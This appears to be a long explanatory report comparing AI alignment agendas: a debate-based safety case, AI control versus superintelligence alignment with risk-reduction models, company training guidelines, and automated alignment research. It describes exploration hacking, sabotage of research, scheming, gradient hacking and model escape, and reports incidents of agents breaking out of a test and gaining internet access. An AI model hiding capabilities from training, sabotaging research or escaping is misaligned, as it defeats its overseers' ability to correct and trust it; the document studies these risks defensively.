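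The main objection to strict tests is that they reject useful partial work. A method that would fail with a superintelligence might still be good enough for the first systems that can do alignment research, and those systems could help develop the next method. Christiano hopes for a worst-case solution, but he says he is more optimistic than his critics mostly because he believes improvised methods may well keep working until early AI systems have "completely changed the game".

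Christiano also defended partial work in a reply to Soares, who had classed Christiano's project among those that assume the problem away. The project would train a second network to report what the first one knows. Christiano answered that researchers make progress by finding the hardest difficulty they can describe concretely and trying to solve it, even when they suspect more difficulties will follow. He said his group had already considered several ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for plans internally or working out how to think better. Some of these were real problems, but none seemed fatal. For example, an AI that was aligned so far would be trying to stay aligned as it improved its thinking. Christiano wanted Soares to describe in detail any case he knew of that would defeat the approach.

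Wentworth objected that describing the problem concretely might be the hard part, in which case researchers who only work on what they can already describe will miss it. Christiano compared this objection to telling a cryptographer to ignore a known attack on secure messages because the real danger is unknown attacks. He said that if there is a deeper pattern behind the known problems, people should be able to point to it in particular cases.

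Soares repeatedly praises partial work and wants much more effort on interpretability. But he thinks hardly anyone in the field is working on the problem most likely to kill everyone. He says a hundred fairly independent attempts at that problem would make him more hopeful, even if each was unlikely to succeed.

The case for partial work is strongest if abilities grow smoothly, because developers can then see a method beginning to fail on one generation of models and replace it before the next generation becomes dangerous. Soares expects little more warning than researchers already have, so he thinks a method could pass every test until the sharp left turn and then fail suddenly. The two sides disagree most about the last of Google DeepMind's five assumptions, and good results on today's models are consistent with both views.

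## The safety case for debate as a research plan

Christiano and Soares test an agenda against the worst cases they can describe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, instead starts from the argument a company would have to make before using a system that could do great harm. Its researchers write out this argument, called a safety case, before most of the evidence exists, and plan research projects to produce the missing evidence. They can then judge an agenda by which parts of the argument it could complete.

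Earlier safety case sketches made easier arguments, such as that a model is not capable of a serious cyberattack. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (May 2025) asked what would justify believing that a system capable of egregious harm will not cause it of its own accord. Their main evidence would be theory about how the system was trained, whereas the earlier sketches relied on test results. In a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau explained that tests cannot cover every situation, and that proving a model obeys its specification on every input seems too hard. As a middle course, the institute wants a training method that would provably make a model honest if training fully succeeded, plus data suggesting that it has.

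### A research agent that might sabotage its research

The sketch concerns an AI agent that a company uses for its own AI research. The company keeps the agent in an offline data centre and sends it questions, such as how to design a model so that researchers can remove knowledge from it. In perhaps 12 hours, the agent does work that would take people one or two weeks and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

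A second copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code. It needs a separate safety case because its dangers are different. For example, it might manipulate researchers, or they might come to rely on it too much.

The agent could sabotage the research by faking data or slipping a false claim into a paper. People may not be able to judge such advanced work, so RLHF could reward papers that merely look right. The company therefore trains the agent through debate. Buhl and colleagues say the company would have to defend four claims:

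1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate gives mostly correct answers.
3. It continues to do so once the company puts it to work.
4. The remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The safety case for debate defines "honest" as giving correct answers, which is stricter than the everyday meaning, since an honest person can be mistaken. It concludes that its argument was not strong with the techniques available in 2025.

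### Learning to debate well

In debate training, the judge can be a model that imitates a person, and the debaters' rewards depend on who wins. The debaters have learned the game when they reach an equilibrium, a state in which neither could increase its expected reward by playing differently.

If further training hardly raises the reward and the answers look sensible, the debaters have probably exhausted the small improvements to their strategies. A company would find it much harder to show that no large change would help. Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak theoretical evidence that a computer can quickly solve certain games in which one player moves first and a table can list every move, but nobody can list everything a debater might say. The company would also need a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium at all.

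The largest gap in this part of the argument is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. Suppose a debater knows a type of counterargument that would win many rounds but would also teach people where models hide flaws in code. If it never uses the counterargument, it never earns the reward for it, so the reward levels off and training appears to have finished. Buhl and colleagues think this is the main way training could fail unnoticed, but they call that mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank.

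Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. They find this more promising than trying to detect scheming, because it doesn't require defining scheming first. They offer several ideas for obtaining a guarantee but no working method. A company could freeze one debater and train its opponent hard against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably was not holding back. This test could mislead if both debaters are copies of one model, since the opponent may avoid the same arguments for the same reasons. The company could also sample many attempts from a model it trusts and use the best result as a minimum for what the debater should be able to find. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will require new ways of looking inside models.

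### From good debating to correct answers

An exploration guarantee does little for safety if the game rewards the wrong thing, because a model that explored such a game thoroughly would only become better at winning it.

Nobody can check the agent's hardest answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure that would be far too large to run. It lays out every possible argument and counterargument as a branching tree and consults a judge at the end of every branch. They assume this would produce mostly correct answers, and they want to show that a debate along a single branch gives the same answers. They compare such a debate to a game of Go, which follows one of a vast number of possible paths but still provides evidence about which player is better.

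In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and can cross-examine each other, a judge with limited time can settle a very large class of problems, including some whose solutions would take exponentially long just to check. Real debaters have limited computing power, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but by May 2025 researchers had not managed to extend this result to debates with little or no such difference. The research agent would outdo its judges mainly through skill rather than extra information, so the successful experiments don't show whether debate works in the most important case.

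The main threat to this claim is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. For example, Alice might defend a false result with a calculation of 1,000 steps. Bob knows the result is false but cannot find the mistake. In older forms of debate he had to identify the flaw or lose, so a dishonest debater could use such arguments to force a draw. According to *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the institute's alignment agenda from the same month, a dishonest debater can produce such an argument in polynomial time, while an honest one would need exponential time to refute it.

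Buhl and colleagues hoped to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments with "prover-estimator debate", a new form of debate that was then unpublished. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims and Bob assigns each a probability, so he does not have to locate the flaw. The aim is to set the rewards so that obfuscation is a losing strategy.

Prover-estimator debate works only for stable questions, where a small change in the probabilities does not change the answer. Long arguments can easily be unstable. If an argument has 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them hold is about 37 percent when each is 99 percent certain and about 90 percent when each is 99.9 percent certain. Bob's answer would depend on whether he could tell 99 percent from 99.9 percent. The method gives no answer to an unstable question, which is safe, but a company whose agent often declined to answer would be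 tempted to use a less careful one. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence about how many research questions are stable.

Even with a perfect protocol, the answers depend on the judges. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a bias that many people share would not. In mathematics, a company could compare judges' decisions with known answers, though good results there might not carry over to questions that nobody can check. Alice might also use a word in different senses in different branches of her argument, and a judge who saw only one branch would not notice. Cross-examination catches this, but prover-estimator debate does not. Some true statements may also be hard to defend step by step. For example, an experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project will fail without being able to explain why.

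### Keeping the agent honest at work

An agent that answered correctly in training may behave differently in deployment, because the questions are new or because it had only been pretending. The company therefore continues debate training throughout deployment, subjecting every action to debate and retraining the agent at regular intervals. It also trains a version of the model to check finished papers, runs several debates on each paper, and uses only those that pass them all. The argument for this claim is the simplest of the four. The company mainly has to show that it set up the retraining correctly and retrains often enough.

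Retraining after a mistake is acceptable only in what Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of steps before the company retrains the agent, T the total number of steps, and ε′ the error rate that debate leaves behind. Ignoring constant factors, the loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is then at most about

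ρk√T + ρε′T.

Dividing this by T gives the average loss per step, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term comes from slow retraining and shrinks as the agent takes more steps, but the second comes from debate's own errors and does not shrink.

Buhl and colleagues assume that those errors happen when they do the most harm, because a scheming agent would save its bad actions for those moments. The company must therefore show that successful sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can get away with. Suppose that sabotaging a paper takes at least 50 bad actions, and that the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1 percent. It would get away with about 10, which is too few. But online training might make the agent capable enough to do it with 5, or ten runs might cooperate and accumulate 100. Resetting the data centre should prevent that cooperation, but copies of the same model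 might make matching choices without exchanging messages.

The evidence for this claim would be expert analysis of how sabotage could happen and outside checks that the company follows its own procedure. Buhl and colleagues work through only sabotage by false papers. They mention the dangers that the agent sends out malicious code or escapes from the data centre, but leave these for similar arguments.

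The approach fails if a single action can cause a catastrophe, which they expect to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. It would be most directly useful for early systems that do alignment research under careful restrictions.

### Dividing up the missing work

Under the institute's alignment agenda, researchers restate the gaps as questions in established fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, then look for specialists who are not yet working on alignment and fund them. The plan has a good counterfactual case because many of these people would otherwise be doing something else. The team thinks there are already enough known problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

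A good example is the problem of "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding the situations in which an apparently well-behaved model would behave badly. Interpretability researchers can work on this without understanding the whole network. Researchers who design debates can assume that somebody will solve it and carry on with their own part. The agenda contains many such problems, including these:

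| What is missing | Work for theorists | Work for experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| A defence against obfuscated arguments | Let prover-estimator debate work even if the prover is bad at estimating probabilities | Find out whether obfuscated arguments really appear in AI debates |
| Stable answers | Find ways to turn unstable computations into stable ones | Change inputs slightly and see whether the answers of people and AI systems change |
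| Exploration guarantees | Use learning theory to predict what change in training data would produce a given behaviour | Train models to avoid exploring, then try to detect and prevent it |
| Reliable judges | Design debates in which biased judgements cannot decide the answer | Compare different ways of organising human judging |
| Protection against subtle steering | Define a search method that a model cannot exploit | Test training methods on tasks with a hidden harmful objective |

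The last row concerns requests with many acceptable answers. An agent could write a working program every time but always choose the version that leaves room for a later attack. Each program would look fine on its own, so debate about single answers might not catch the pattern.

Some of these problems became better defined in 2025. The team had already published on bad contexts. For biased judges, it proposed assuming that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions. A debate protocol could then check whether that many errors, placed in the worst possible way, would reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if so. This is still a big assumption about people, but a weaker one than assuming their errors are random. A team member also wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the alignment problem, and that this was encouraging because exploration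 hacking might be solvable. In August 2025 the institute published more problem lists, on learning theory and on guarantees for reinforcement learning, as part of a programme called the Alignment Project.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a related measurement of "monitorability" during training, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This would help if a model wrote down its reasons for avoiding a strategy, but it would reveal little about a model that avoided one without writing anything about it. OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, so it depended heavily on security and isolation.

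### Which agendas could complete the argument

The same sketch gives a way to compare agendas that otherwise have little in common.

| Agenda | Claim it could support | What it would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and similar oversight methods | Good debaters give correct answers | A game that dishonest models lose |
| Research on human judgement | Good debaters give correct answers | Judges with fewer shared biases |
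| Learning theory | Training has made the agent good at debate | Evidence that training has really finished |
| Interpretability | Training has made the agent good at debate | Ways to find behaviour that the model is hiding |
| AI control | The remaining errors are tolerable | Limits on the damage that each error can do |

Tests of a model's behaviour do not fit into one row, but they could provide separate evidence for the overall conclusion. Buhl and colleagues think several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. ARC's theoretical work and Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aim at something close to honesty, so they might replace debate in the argument.

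All four claims have to hold, so work on the weakest is often most valuable. Suppose a funder gives the claims, in order, a 30, 40, 80 and 70 percent chance of holding, each assuming that the earlier ones do. The whole argument then has about a 7 percent chance of holding. Doubling the chance that training has produced good debaters would raise this to 13 percent, while guaranteeing that the company can tolerate the remaining errors would raise it only to 10 percent. The funder still has to ask which improvement researchers could achieve.

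Someone who doubts that debate will ever work could reject the entire table. One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to succeed but thought work on many of its subproblems would be useful anyway. Pfau also expects the subproblems to remain important if another oversight method replaces debate. This seems right for exploration hacking, which could affect any method that trains a model on rewards. It is less true of obfuscated arguments. Someone unsure about debate therefore has a reason to fund work on exploration hacking first.

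The comparison also depends on which system the safety case covers. Buhl and colleagues assume an agent that is only slightly superhuman, so they can ignore gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Agent foundations, which Soares considers work on the real problem, has no obvious place in their argument, but it might be central to a safety case for a system that had gone through the sharp left turn he describes. It is unclear whether anyone could write such a case.

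### The objection from safety engineering

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, where Britain formally introduced them in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the method. Engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. According to the paper, AI safety cases mostly try to show that a finished model is safe to deploy because its developer has looked for problems and found none. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps.

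Feakins and colleagues recommend a method that begins with a list of hazards, meaning possible sources of harm. Developers remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record the remaining risk. A named person then decides whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that knows about biological and chemical weapons. Its developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data. RLHF can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but imperfectly, so the developer adds another kind of safety training. The named person must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, including any side effects of RLHF, such as a tendency to flatter users.

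This would make a company's decisions easier to check, but it would not supply the evidence that alignment lacks. Under British safety rules, companies are expected to reduce risks until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To apply that rule to scheming, a company needs some idea of how much each measure reduces the risk. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many quantitative methods from engineering may not work well on AI.

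Their criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch. Buhl and colleagues cover training and continued retraining after deployment, but they start with a model that has already learned from text and say little about the decisions that produced it. A safety case covering the system's whole life would create a demand for research on those decisions. For example, before choosing a new design that made a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read, a company would want to know how much harder the model would be to monitor.

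Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision somebody has already made. Greenblatt has a similar worry and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. The danger seems smaller when researchers use a safety case to plan their work. The institute's researchers want to find gaps in the case because they fund people to fix them, whereas a company with a model ready for release has an incentive not to find any.

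### OpenAI's proposal and the demand for research

Companies have begun to write safety cases themselves. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about a report on one of Anthropic's models, describes reviewers who disagreed on details but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic has since committed to writing similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier.

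OpenAI proposed requiring a safety argument earlier, during training. In July 2026, some of its agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

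OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover how developers train a model, isolate it and monitor it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure around them. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

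A rule like this would make the evidence needed to continue a run financially valuable. If a halted run costs a company $2 million a day, a test that shortens the halt by a month is worth about $60 million to the company. Writing the dissent also requires knowing how safety measures fail, which adds to the demand.

But the company would mostly want evidence it can get quickly. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, which don't cover deployment, include repairing training tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether models recognise tests, keeping tamper-proof records, and repeatedly attacking its own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run. A company can begin much of this engineering at once. A proof that honest debaters win would help with the same safety case,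 but a training team cannot wait years for one.

Recent incidents have also raised the priority of securing the offline data centre, which Buhl and colleagues assumed was secure enough in their debate sketch. According to Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with additional safeguards, and later that month the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. If a model can escape, the company can no longer limit the number of harmful actions the model takes by resetting the data centre, so the argument that some errors are tolerable fails even if debate works.

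The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but thought that following all of them would still not be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He was wary of working through a list of known risks, and wanted a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if the company prevented it. The worry about lists also applies to Buhl and colleagues, who include an explicit claim that they have identified all the relevant dangers and would support it with threat modelling and expert advice.

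By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It also expects to depend more on alignment as a model gains access to more of the outside world. Evidence about honesty would then become harder to do without, particularly for a company that wants to deploy a model whose work people cannot check. Whether a company pays for such research depends partly on who can reject its safety case. OpenAI's guidelines let auditors check the argument, but its own executives hold the power to reject it. For now, the institute's grants can support theoretical work that a company does not need for its next training run.

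## Estimating the risk reduction from AI control and automated alignment research

A funder can use a safety case to find the weakest claim, but someone choosing between agendas also wants to know how much risk each would remove. The usual method is to assign a probability to each link in a theory of impact and multiply the probabilities. Since 2025, researchers have argued over what such an estimate would show for AI control. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can rely on AI systems to do alignment research.

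### Multiplying the factors

The estimate usually has five factors:

risk reduction = chance that the threat arises × chance that the agenda succeeds in time × chance that developers adopt the result × chance that nobody else would have solved the problem × share of the harm averted

Each factor assumes that the earlier ones hold. Take an invented project to build a monitor that catches AI research agents sabotaging their own work:

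| Factor | Invented value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage would cause a catastrophe if nobody built a monitor | 20% | 20% |
| The monitor works before such agents are in use | 50% | 10% |
| Companies adopt it | 40% | 4% |
| Nobody else would have built an equivalent | 25% | 1% |
| Share of these catastrophes that it stops | 60% | 0.6% |

The project cuts the risk from 20 percent to 19.4 percent. If adoption doubles, the reduction doubles to 1.2 percentage points. If another team is nearly finished, so that the fourth factor is 5 percent instead of 25, the reduction falls to 0.12 points, although the monitor is as good as before. A monitor that stopped every catastrophe would raise the reduction only to 1 point. Choosing a problem that nobody else would solve could raise it to 2.4 points.

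Small errors in the factors compound quickly. If each true value could be from half to double the invented one, capped at 100 percent, the risk reduction could range from 0.02 to 16 percentage points. An estimate like this is therefore more useful for finding which factor matters than for producing a total.

The factors also depend on each other. Suppose that companies are equally likely to be careful or reckless. Careful companies face a 10 percent risk from sabotage and have a 70 percent chance of adopting the monitor, while reckless companies face a 30 percent risk and have a 10 percent chance of adopting it. The averages are still 20 and 40 percent, which multiply to 8 percent. But the chance that the threat arises at a company that has the monitor is only 5 percent, because the companies at greatest risk are the least likely to adopt it. This reduces the project's impact from 0.6 points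 to under 0.4.

Time and adoption are similarly linked. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes scenarios with decreasing political will, from ten years of safety work under strong international cooperation to a leading company using its own lead of two to nine months for this work. With less political will, researchers have less time and a smaller chance that anyone adopts their work.

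The result also estimates the effect of a whole project, not of adding one more person to it. If 30 researchers together reduce risk by 0.6 points, they average 0.02 points each, but a thirty-first would probably reduce it by less because the others have already taken the most promising tasks.

### Wentworth's case against control

AI control aims to prevent a catastrophe even if the AI systems a company uses are scheming against it. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argued that control addresses only a small part of the total risk. In terms of the five factors, he thinks the first is too small for the others to matter much.

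Wentworth divides the future into two stages. In the first, companies have AI systems of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. In the second, they have superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody solves some hard technical problems first. Control is meant for the first stage, and its supporters hope that the early systems will help solve those problems.

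Wentworth considers 2 to 20 percent a sensible estimate of the chance that early systems scheme successfully, but he thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere. In his median story of how everyone dies, a company asks an early system to work out how to align a superintelligence. The system produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, and the company's alignment team has only worked on much weaker systems. The company believes it has a solution and goes ahead.

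He lists several variations. The system may flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. The researchers may ask it to criticise its own proposal and receive a convincing defence with a fatal gap. They may also correctly conclude from examining the system that it is not scheming, but wrongly believe that its work is sound. Control would not help with any of these. The AI plays little part in some of the other failures he describes, such as when the company's leaders want only the appearance of safety or a large organisation implements a simplified version of a good solution.

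Wentworth also doubted that what researchers learn from control would carry over to stronger systems. A future model might reason at such length that its notes resemble the records of an entire society. Nobody could read them all, and a sample would not show what the system as a whole was doing. He compared this to a charity that constantly discusses poverty but does little to reduce it.

### Shlegeris's reply

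Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, commented that Wentworth's post was a reasonable account of the agenda's limitations but a very unconvincing argument that control should receive less than about 20 percent of all safety research effort. He thought that stopping an early scheming system from escaping or massively sabotaging research was quite robustly good, and that sceptics should have to show why people could ignore the problem.

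Shlegeris gave no number for how much risk control would remove. He said a proper estimate would require detailed forecasts, such as whether an escaped AI might push companies into building a superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided. He also clarified that control includes getting useful research out of a scheming AI, although researchers had so far mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing sudden catastrophes. He considered getting useful research out of an AI that isn't scheming a separate problem, and wanted people to work on that too.

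About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their point of disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth's reasons include the possibility that reading a model's written reasoning will work well enough, and that the most important systems will arrive before there are huge numbers of highly capable ones. Shlegeris replied that the slop problem is probably much harder to solve if the systems are also scheming.

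Other commenters disputed what control is for. Some said that the early systems only have to help build successors at least as trustworthy as human researchers, which is easier than aligning a superintelligence, and that those successors can do the rest of the alignment work. This would weaken Wentworth's argument considerably, but this approach still requires sound work on the first successor.

Another objection was that control has capability externalities, since companies that learn to get useful research out of untrustworthy systems may use it to build superintelligence sooner. Shlegeris acknowledged that this might be right, but pointed out that the same objection applies to anything that gives developers more options during that period. One commenter thought control would help safety research more than capabilities research, because a schemer would rather sabotage safety research. Another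 was unsure, because a schemer might also fear being destroyed by a later superintelligence and so want to slow capabilities research.

### A model with two phases

One commenter put numbers on Wentworth's two stages. Let p1 be the chance of catastrophe in the first phase and p2 the chance in the second, if humanity gets that far. If the two are independent, the chance of surviving both is

(1 − p1)(1 − p2).

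The commenter set p1 at 10 percent and p2 at 99 percent, so the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percent. He then assumed that spending a billion dollars on control would cut p1 to 5 percent, while spending the same sum on aligning superintelligence would cut p2 to 98 percent. Control would raise the chance of survival to 0.95 percent, and alignment would raise it to 1.8 percent, a gain 18 times as large.

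The commenter nevertheless concluded that the model did not count against control, because control and alignment research are both excellent uses of money. That is a fair point, since with 8 billion people alive, a gain of 0.05 percentage points would save 4 million lives on average, at $250 each. But Wentworth's question was where researchers should work, and on these numbers a researcher who could do either should choose alignment.

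The commenter chose the cuts so that each roughly halves the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), even though p1 halves while p2 barely moves. The odds go from 1/9 to about 1/19 in the first phase and from 99 to 49 in the second. This assumes that both fields are equally neglected and tractable, so the same money reduces the logarithm of the odds by the same amount in each.

With that assumption, it is possible to work out in general which phase gives the larger gain. Write L for the log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)). When L changes slightly, p changes p(1 − p) times as much. A small cut δ in L therefore lowers p by about p(1 − p)δ, and the chance of surviving the phase rises from

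1 − p to (1 − p)(1 + pδ).

Overall survival is the product of survival in the two phases, so it also grows by a factor of 1 + pδ. This proportional gain depends on the risk in the phase where the work takes place, not on the risk in the other phase. A cut of δ = 0.1 raises survival by about 1 percent if the phase has a 10 percent risk, and by about 10 percent if it has a 99 percent risk. For small cuts, then, the gain from alignment is about 10 times as large. The ratio is 18 when the odds are halved because that is a large cut.

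The comparison also depends heavily on tractability. If money spent on control cut the log-odds ten times as much, the two fields would be about equal for small cuts. A tenfold difference is not absurd, because Redwood's control researchers think companies can meet their standard for early systems without fundamental breakthroughs, whereas Wentworth says nobody knows how to solve the problems of superintelligence.

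The conclusion also depends on p2. The table keeps p1 at 10 percent and halves the odds of failure in one phase at a time. The last column gives the best budget split between the two fields, assuming that each doubling of a field's spending reduces the log-odds of failure in its phase by the same amount. Under that assumption, each field's share should be proportional to the remaining risk in its phase.

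| Second-phase risk | Survival at the start | After control work | After alignment work | Best share for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.4% | 60% | 17% |
| 30% | 63% | 66.3% | 74.1% | 25% |
| 10% | 81% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 50% |

Shlegeris's 20 percent fits a second-phase risk of about 40 percent, and it is not far from what the model gives for a pessimist. If p1 is 20 percent, the top of the range that Wentworth called sensible, control's best share is 17 percent even when p2 is 99 percent. So a large difference in each field's marginal value can go with a fairly small difference over budgets, if returns diminish as the formula assumes. Shlegeris and Wentworth may disagree less about how many people should work on control than their arguments suggest.

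### When the phases depend on each other

Independence is the weakest assumption in the model, and Wentworth's own argument contradicts it. He thinks p2 is high because early systems will do bad alignment research. If they did good research, p2 would fall, so p2 depends on what happens in the first phase.

An invented example shows how much this changes. In it, early systems have a 30 percent chance of scheming. In a third of those cases they cause a catastrophe directly, which gives the same p1 of 10 percent as before. In the other two thirds they quietly sabotage the alignment research, and p2 stays at 99 percent. If the systems are not scheming, they have a 20 percent chance of producing sound research, which lowers p2 to 50 percent. Otherwise they produce slop, and p2 stays at 99 percent.

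| What improves | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.76% |
| Control halves the chance of a direct catastrophe | 7.81% |
| Control does that and also prevents sabotage of research | 10.3% |
| The chance of sound research doubles to 40% | 14.6% |
| Control does both its jobs, and the chance of sound research doubles | 19.6% |

Control that only prevents a direct catastrophe gains 0.05 points, as little as in the original model, because most of the people it saves die in the second phase. If it also makes schemers do research as good as an honest system's, it gains about 2.5 points, 50 times as much. Shlegeris's correction about scope therefore matters more to his case than his comment suggested. Working on slop gains more, about 6.8 points, which supports Wentworth. But both kinds of progress together gain 11.8 points, more than their sum, because controlling a schemer helps more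 when its research would be good, and better research methods help more when fewer systems are sabotaging them.

The risks in the two phases may also have a common cause, which would lower the estimated benefit of control. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. In the easy case p1 is 2 percent and p2 is 10 percent, and in the hard case they are 18 and 90 percent. The averages are 10 and 50 percent. If the risks were independent, halving p1 would raise the probability of survival by 2.5 percentage points. Here it raises it by only 0.9, because most of the early catastrophes that control prevents are in the hard case, where humanity will probably not survive the second phase anyway.

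There may also be more than two phases. Wentworth points out that each generation of AI has to help align the next, all the way to superintelligence. If there are ten handovers and each has a 95 percent chance of going well, the chance that all of them do is about 60 percent.

### Automated research on failures that have a score

How likely early systems are to do sound alignment research is partly an empirical question, and researchers began to produce evidence on it in 2026. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, asks whether models that already help build their successors can also speed up alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that human researchers are the bottleneck, because there are more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their agents outperformed human researchers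 on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

In a larger test in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (flattering users) and jailbreaks. Each problem came with three to five public benchmarks, and the agents had to find a way to train a small model to do better on all of them.

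Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing results, and then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and tried again, producing 1,601 methods in all.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

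(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60 percent, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents.

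Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap. On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the gains did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, so the result depends on people having already built several good tests.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a more cautiously titled version of the same paper, compares the agents with 28 safety researchers who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven problems the people attempted, the best automated method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each attempt and the people could not. The agents'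 result is also the best of about 150 scored methods for each problem, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the experiment mainly as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests and refining the agents' best methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

Their last experiment comes closest to testing the link between phases. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 percent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5's best set had about 2,400 examples, while one published training procedure for an open model used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers.

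This is a real case of a weaker model helping to align a stronger one, but the evidence is limited. The models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used simulated conversations with an auditing tool as an independent check. Here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on those same audits, so a high score is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

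The agents' methods were rarely new. On sycophancy, 98 percent of them had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on published work. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results. These results are encouraging for well-studied problems, but the problems of superintelligence have much less literature to build on.

### Research without a score

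Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied a task that no program can score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate computing credits, then asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper.

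The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering. The agents also started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original authors. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave them up quickly and concluded that the effects they were looking for did not exist. One reviewer called the reasoning a "proof by example".

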